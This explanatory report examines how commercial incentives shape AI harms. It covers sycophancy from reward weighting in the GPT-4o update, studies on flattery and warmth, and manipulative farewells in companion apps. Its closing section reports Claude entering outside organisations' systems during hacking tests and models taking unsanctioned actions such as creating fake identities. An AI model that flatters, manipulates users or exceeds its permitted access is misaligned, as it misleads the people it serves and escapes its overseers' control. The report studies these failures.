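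Developers usually combine approval with other signals, such as accuracy, and give each a weight. Suppose a user shows a model a business plan with a serious mistake in the costs. One answer points out the mistake, while the other praises the plan and barely mentions costs. At first the developer gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and approval 0.4. Later it adds a second measure of approval, also weighted 0.4, and each answer gets the same score on it as on the first. Approval now has a total weight of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for accuracy.

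| Answer | Accuracy | Approval | Reward at first | Reward with the extra approval signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The extra signal makes the flattering answer win, even though the developer never reduced the weight on accuracy. Accuracy's share of the total weight fell from 60% to 43%, and in this example the flattering answer wins whenever that share is below about 44%.

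Even a narrow win can change behaviour a lot. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, the odds of the flattering answer afterwards are

odds = e^((*r_B* − *r_A*) / *β*)

where B is the flattering answer and *β* is the strength of the penalty. With a *β* of 0.02, the extra signal raises the chance of the flattering answer from about 0.1% to 73%. With a stronger penalty, a *β* of 0.1, the chance rises from 20% to 55%.

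A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions of a product, can also lead a company to choose a more flattering model after training has finished. Suppose a company makes five versions of a model and releases the one that brings back the most users. If flattery and return rates have a correlation of 0.5 across versions, the released version will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than a typical one, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

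### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it tested many small changes to post-training separately, then combined the best into a single model.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The worked example above shows how this could happen, although OpenAI has not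 published the reward weights it used.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The company also does what it calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model. Some of them said the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its changed tone. OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

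The company trusted favourable numbers over the uneasy impressions of a few experts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. That night OpenAI changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

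*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and invite some users to try new models earlier.

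These accounts are unusually candid for a company describing its own mistake, but they leave out some of what OpenAI was measuring.

### What OpenAI was measuring

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the newspaper that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial among researchers, who were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

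The version OpenAI released that month, known internally as HH, did best in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says that testers liked the model and that A/B tests measure "usage patterns", but it doesn't report the higher return rate.

The two accounts also differ about the warnings. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a channel to discuss it. If the team did so before the release, as the newspaper's account implies, OpenAI had a clearer warning than it admitted.

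Withdrawing HH did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also one of the updates Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. In August the company introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusional beliefs.

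Some users complained that the new model was colder. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced more competition than ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

#### Do subscriptions remove the incentive?

OpenAI argues that a company funded by subscriptions has no reason to maximise the time people spend with its product, because a subscriber pays the same however long they use it. In August 2025 it said it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. A spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI also tracks whether users return, because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

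A business that charges a flat subscription doesn't earn more when people spend more time with its model, but it does need them to renew. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $200. If a more agreeable model reduces cancellations to 8%, the average subscriber pays $250, even if nobody spends more time using it.

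Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness, but a company can't tell from them whether someone came back for help or for praise. The April update is also a problem for the argument, because ChatGPT carried no advertisements then. OpenAI earned money from consumers mainly through subscriptions, and it still released a sycophantic model after favourable tests.

### Models that learn to win an audience

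OpenAI changed many things at once in April 2025, so the episode cannot show how much any one reward signal contributed. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a more controlled test of what happens when a model learns from an audience's choices.

The researchers used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. In the sales task, a model read a real description of an electronic product and wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitch that the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Two other tasks used political candidates' biographies, with simulated voters as the audience, and news articles, with simulated social media users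 as the audience.

Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou measured how often audiences preferred the trained model's message to the original model's. They also had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table shows some results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Wins against the original model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
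|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The false claims were often small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The models made these claims despite instructions to stay truthful.

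Harmful behaviour got worse in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, which included falsehoods, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe acts. The exception was Llama on social media, where its posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers. The experiment therefore shows that training on an audience's choices can make a model less honest, but it doesn't show that dishonesty won the audience over.

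The paper's best-known figures also make the trade-off look neater than it was. Its summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two versions of Llama that were trained differently. The 14% is also a relative increase, equal to about a third of a percentage point in absolute terms.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. But the simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return it or leave a bad review. Real sellers face returns, bad reviews and consumer-protection law, so they should have more reason to be honest than El and Zou's models did.

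#### Training for warmth

A model can become more sycophantic even if its developer only wants it to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's answers from 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, then asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

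The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question.

The researchers tested several other explanations. Warm models wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference. They mostly did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same answers, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Warmth itself therefore seems to be responsible, perhaps because people often avoid contradicting each other when they are being kind, and models learn both habits from human writing.

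Commercial developers have more sophisticated methods than this experiment used and may be able to train a model to be both warm and accurate. But the standard tests would not have revealed a problem. The results of OpenAI's automated tests were similarly reassuring in April 2025.

### What users choose, and what they think later

Many people prefer to be flattered. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

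This matters because people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a separate experiment in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied the effects of sycophancy over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, because flattery could do the most damage there.

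After three weeks, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral version. They did not spend less time with other people, and the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being. These effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The study was too short to show whether the effects would grow or fade.

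In another part of the research, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

#### Approval before and after acting on the advice

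Laboratory studies have to invent situations, but Anthropic has records of real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm, without evidence, that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them.

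Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. The cause was usually sycophantic agreement with something the user already believed, and much less often invention by the model. Users also contributed by asking Claude to confirm their theories or write their messages, and they seldom pushed back.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A developer who trained a model on those ratings alone would therefore reward the risky conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored riskier answers higher.

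Anthropic reports that conversations received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average when they showed signs that users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted moral judgements that were not their own. Some users, for example, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and came back to say they regretted it. But people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations highly.

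OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should therefore help with bad advice that users soon regret, such as advice to send a cruel message, because later ratings would reflect that regret. It is unlikely to help when a user has come to believe in a conspiracy theory, since that user may be just as satisfied a year later.

The ratings are imperfect evidence. Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. These problems would also affect any company that trained on the ratings.

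### Flattery or good listening?

Some of what researchers count as sycophancy may be good manners. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changing one's judgement to please someone from showing that one has listened. A friend can say "I see why you were angry, but you owe her an apology" without changing their judgement. Yet several popular tests of sycophancy penalise a model for validating the user's feelings, softening its language or being positive, whatever verdict it reaches.

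To test this, Isley and colleagues took posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose most popular human reply said yes, and had a model rewrite those replies to be more understanding. The rewrites kept the verdict 97.9% of the time but scored much higher for sycophancy.

They then showed 200 people pairs of original and rewritten replies that reached the same conclusion. Participants rated the rewritten versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. Rewriting a model's replies raised ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because the originals were already fairly understanding. The preference held among participants who thought the person asking was in the wrong.

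This objection weakens some of the evidence that people want flattery. In the experiment where 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, a second step had removed validating language from the neutral version. Some participants may have chosen the sycophantic version because it seemed attentive and the neutral one seemed cold, which fits the reasons they gave. But participants in Isley and colleagues' study were judging replies to somebody else, and people may find it easier to admire tactful criticism when they aren't receiving it.

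Isley and colleagues also measured whether models really change their judgement to favour the user. They described each conflict to a model twice, once in the user's own words and once from a neutral point of view. A case scored 1 if the model blamed the user less in the user's version, 0 if it blamed the user more, and ½ if its verdict stayed the same. An average of 0.5 means the model does not favour the user. Three commercial models released in 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored between 0.47 and 0.50. An older open model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.56.

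Telling a model to be more understanding brought some of the favouritism back, raising Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.49 to 0.54. When the researchers had each model reach its verdict first and then rewrite the answer in a more understanding way, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50. So a developer can please users with understanding answers without giving in to them, if it separates the verdict from the tone. However, the test covers only one kind of deference, and these models may still defer to users in other situations, such as when a user keeps insisting on a false claim.

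### Three causes of sycophancy

Ordinary preference training can produce sycophancy without any commercial motive. Raters like answers that agree with them, the preference model learns to score those answers highly, and the main model learns to give them. The warmth experiment shows that a developer can produce sycophancy even without collecting ratings, just by choosing a friendly style. If these training choices were the only cause, companies could fix sycophancy by changing the reward signals and would lose little by doing so.

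The commercial cause was OpenAI's deliberate pursuit of engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. The company wanted people to return, and it released a version that did well on this measure despite its own experts' doubts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not report that anyone at OpenAI intended to build a model that flattered users. A research lab with no usage targets might have trained the same model, but it would have had less reason to overrule its experts.

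Users would still ask chatbots to take their side even if a developer had perfect reward signals and no interest in revenue. Some complained when GPT-5 did so less. A charity could disappoint these users with little harm to itself, but a company in a competitive market may lose them to a rival, so users' demand and the company's pursuit of engagement reinforce each other.

All three were present in April 2025. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affected the training, return rates helped make HH the favourite, and users in the A/B tests liked it. OpenAI's explanation focuses on the training, which is the least embarrassing of the three for a company, but the public evidence can't establish how much each contributed.

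Commercial pressure can also discourage flattery. A business that pays for help with software wants to hear about its bugs, and public ridicule forced OpenAI to withdraw HH within days. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, and the neutral scores of the 2026 models suggest that others have improved too. These companies were still competing for users, so evidently a company can pursue profit and still make its models less sycophantic.

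Companies face a harder test when honesty loses them users, as apparently happened with GPT-5, at least in Turley's view. OpenAI kept the safer model but let customers choose a personality for it, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". A friendly style need not be sycophantic, but the experiments on warmth suggest that OpenAI would have to check each personality for sycophancy.

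## How harm arises in products used by the public

A product with a billion users can hurt many people even if it rarely goes wrong. The number of people it harms in a week is roughly

*H* = *N* × *p* × *q*

where *N* is the number of users, *p* is the share of them in a situation where a bad answer could do serious damage, and *q* is how much the product raises the chance of that damage. If the product helps these people more often than it hurts them, *q* is negative. A charity and a company with equally large audiences have the same *N*. The profit motive matters if it leads a company to build a bigger audience than it can look after, or to make choices that raise *q*.

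### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates *p* for three kinds of distress. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | People, at 800 million users |
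|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows overlap. OpenAI also warns that its detection system flags some users by mistake, as a test for a rare disease does. Suppose one user in 1,000 is planning suicide, and the system flags 90% of them along with 6 in every 10,000 other users. It will flag about 0.15% of all users, and about 40% of those flags will be wrong.

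Even when a flag is correct, ChatGPT may not have caused the distress. In a 2023 US government survey, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them showed signs of it in five or six weeks of that year, the weekly rate would also be about 0.15%. Unhappy people may be more likely than others to confide in a chatbot. ChatGPT could therefore be raising or lowering the rate among its users.

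The effect is very hard to measure. If talking to ChatGPT raised or lowered the chance of a crisis by a tenth of a percentage point among the 1.2 million people in the first row, there would be 1,200 more or fewer crises every week. If the usual chance were 1%, a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group, all at risk of suicide, to detect that difference reliably.

Reporters have found far fewer cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The press probably never reports most such crises, and ChatGPT probably doesn't harm most of the users OpenAI flags, so the true number of people harmed could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

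In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the updated GPT-5's answers counted as acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. But even experts often disagree about what makes a good answer. The clinicians who helped OpenAI judge answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

### Feeds ranked for engagement

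Social networks reached this scale long before chatbots did, and researchers have had more time to study them. Most networks choose which posts to show by predicting what the user will do with each one. A typical score is

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

where each *p* is the chance of an action, such as a like or a reply, and each *w* is the weight the company gives to that action. When Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose a pleasant post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while an infuriating one has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. The pleasant post scores 0.12 and the infuriating one 0.43, so the infuriating post goes to the top.

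*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens in practice. The researchers collected the ten posts that Twitter's ranking put first for each of 806 users, and the ten newest posts from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order. The ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about that side, and users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking had chosen. Ranking posts by what users said they valued reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more opinions they already shared.

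In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-term effects after Twitter had become X. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. People who switched to the chronological feed did not move in the opposite direction, probably because they still followed accounts they had found through the ranking. Neither switch had a detectable effect on well-being or on hostility between the parties.

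Ranking for engagement therefore makes people use a company's product more, and it can show them things they would not choose. These experiments do not show that it makes people unhappy. A nonprofit has less reason to rank posts this way, and Mastodon, a social network developed by a nonprofit, shows posts in chronological order by default. But Mastodon is far smaller than Facebook, and a chronological feed on a network of Facebook's size would still carry a lot of bullying.

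### Meta's settlement with the states

American states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children. They alleged that the company deceived the public about the risks, built features that encourage compulsive use, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. A trial began in California on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

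Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its competitors accept similar rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The guaranteed part averages $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

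The design changes may matter more to Meta than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
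- the option of a feed without personalised ranking

Meta must also get better at detecting children's ages and accept an independent auditor. It has six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

Several of these rules directly reduce engagement, which Meta relies on for its advertising income. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, testified that Meta had consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended the company's record in court. The settlement came before a verdict, so it does not establish who was right.

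According to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Meta will pay the last $5.3 billion only if Google and TikTok make three of the same changes and each pay a similar sum. If they do, the daily limit for teenagers will fall from two hours to one. This condition follows the logic of the race models. A company that limits teenagers' use may lose them to YouTube or TikTok, so Meta wanted its rivals to face the same limits. Critics complain that age checks threaten privacy, that some of the rules would be unconstitutional if the government imposed them by law, and that Meta is using a lawsuit to regulate its competitors.

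### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend or a lover, and the conversation is the product. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI, one of the most popular companion services, in 2021 after leaving Google. Shazeer later said that large companies didn't launch anything fun because they saw too much risk to their brands. Google's caution was commercial too, since it had a valuable reputation to protect and a new company did not.

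In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. No court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

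Some companion apps try to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues had a language model pose as a user, chat with six apps and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies to the goodbye used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at a secret. In experiments with human participants, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

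A model could learn this habit from novels and films, where lovers also object to parting, even if its developer had no commercial motive. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between manipulation that developers design to increase engagement and manipulation that emerges by accident from training. The study's 34 participants often failed to notice the subtler kinds, such as flattery, and a few liked them. But a developer that finds such a habit can remove it. The sixth app in the Harvard study, a wellness app called Flourish, never used these tactics. The other companies either had not looked for the problem or had not fixed it, and they had a financial reason not to. Keeping the manipulation may be short-sighted, though, because people who noticed it were more inclined to leave the app for good.

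Profit explains more of the harm from companion chatbots than from general chatbots, because companion companies make money from users' attachment. A charity offering companionship to lonely people would also have some users who became too attached, but it would have little reason to make leaving difficult or to recruit teenagers. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, about a year after Garcia sued.

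The company went bankrupt in October 2026, after the lawsuits and serious trouble with revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Shavell's argument about people who cannot pay for the accidents they cause applies here, because anyone with a new claim must now compete with the company's other creditors. The founders are better placed. Google had rehired both of them before the settlement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

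### The Raine case

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide in April. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later discussed his suicidal thoughts with it for months. His parents allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in them, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations.

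OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's rules by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California courts the same month, four over suicides and three over delusions and breakdowns.

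Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released its most flattering version of GPT-4o, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. OpenAI has acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that the safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, so that ChatGPT may eventually give an answer it should have refused. A nonprofit using the same training methods would probably have had this technical failure too.

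The Raines also blame competition. They allege OpenAI compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 so that it could launch before a rival product from Google. They also allege that, to keep users engaged, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to continue them. If the testing claim is right, commercial pressure increased the risk. The effect of the changed instruction is less clear, because someone in despair may be worse off if the chatbot suddenly refuses to talk.

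OpenAI later spent money on the problem. In September 2025 it began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower models that follow safety rules more consistently, and it brought in more than 90 doctors to advise, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The slower models use more computing power per answer. In October OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%. OpenAI could have made at least some of these changes before the lawsuit, which suggests that it had given them a lower priority.

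A similar but smaller accident happened at a nonprofit, the National Eating Disorders Association in the US. In 2023 it withdrew its chatbot Tessa after it gave dieting advice to people who had come for help with eating disorders. University researchers had designed Tessa with fixed answers, but the company that ran it had added generative AI. The charity, which was not trying to maximise engagement, had failed to keep track of what its supplier had changed, a mistake that any kind of organisation could make.

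### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it can reply publicly to posts on X. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok often generated the images and posted them publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not check what users had asked for, so its total includes some images that nobody would object to. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

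On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. Within a week, X said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes, but Reuters reporters who later tested Grok could still obtain such images. Britain's media regulator and the European Commission both opened investigations in January.

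The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI had relaxed its rules on sexual material to make Grok more popular, and that Musk had promoted a measure called "user active seconds". According to the newspaper, xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The report relied largely on former employees, some of whom may have left on bad terms.

Musk's opinions are another possible explanation. He has long objected to what he calls censorship, and he presented Grok as a less restricted alternative to other chatbots. Google and OpenAI also wanted to grow, but they had stricter limits on such images, which some users found ways around, so profit alone cannot explain the difference. OpenAI and Google also had more business customers to worry about, and notoriety could be good publicity for Grok.

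A nonprofit can also contribute to this kind of harm. LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled a collection of links to billions of images that developers used to train Stable Diffusion, a free image generator. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found that the collection linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the collection until it had removed those links. People have also used versions of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real women, and its developers cannot recall downloaded copies. But these users had to install the software and then find an audience, whereas Grok users could make such images by replying to a post on X, where they already had an audience.

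### Loneliness, therapy and ordinary usefulness

Most chatbot conversations are unlike these cases. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, found that nearly 80% of messages concerned practical advice, information or writing, while only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection.

People also say these tools are worth a lot to them. When the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, the average answer was $98, or about $97 billion a year across all American users. But such answers can overstate how much good a product does. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that the typical Facebook user wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks, yet those who gave it up became slightly happier.

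OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied loneliness more directly in a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, while others talked to a neutral or a more expressive voice. The researchers also assigned personal topics to some people and impersonal topics to others, and let the rest talk about anything.

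These assignments made only modest differences. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to depend less on the chatbot. The people who chose to use ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot and was far too small to measure rare crises.

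Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), led by the same Harvard researcher as the study of manipulative farewells, found that talking to a companion chatbot helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The two studies' findings are compatible, since a person can feel better during a conversation and still have trouble ending it.

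The best evidence of a larger benefit comes from a university trial of Therabot, a chatbot for treating mental illness built by researchers at Dartmouth College. They tested it on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, significantly more than among people on a waiting list. Only 106 people were using Therabot, and staff watched their conversations. Staff stepped in 15 times because a user might be in danger and 13 times because Therabot had said something inappropriate.

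Supervision like that would be expensive for a product as large as ChatGPT. Users sent about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. If 0.05% of them contained signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI later estimated, staff would have to check 9 million messages a week. If each person checked 1,000 a week, this would take 9,000 people. Paying them $60,000 a year each would cost $540 million a year, or about 4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time. A company could afford this if it was willing to earn less, while a charity of the same size would have to persuade its donors to pay. Either would also have to tell users that a stranger might read their messages, and some people confide in a chatbot because they think nobody else will see what they write.

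## How harm arises inside research labs

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. It may reach real websites or computers during a test, or make mistakes in the developer's own research. It may also have abilities, such as hacking, that would be dangerous if a thief copied the model or the company released it with weak safeguards. Developers dealt with all these problems in 2026.

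### Tests that reach the outside world

Developers test how well a model can hack by asking it to break into a simulated network. In several of these tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access, and Claude got into the systems of outside organisations.

Anthropic found three of these incidents in July by searching about 141,000 test records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed some records. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had had on record for about seven months without noticing. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing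 else as serious.

One outside partner had built all the tests involved, so a charity that hired the same partner could have had the same accidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a non-commercial government body, also had problems in its own cyber tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during those tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

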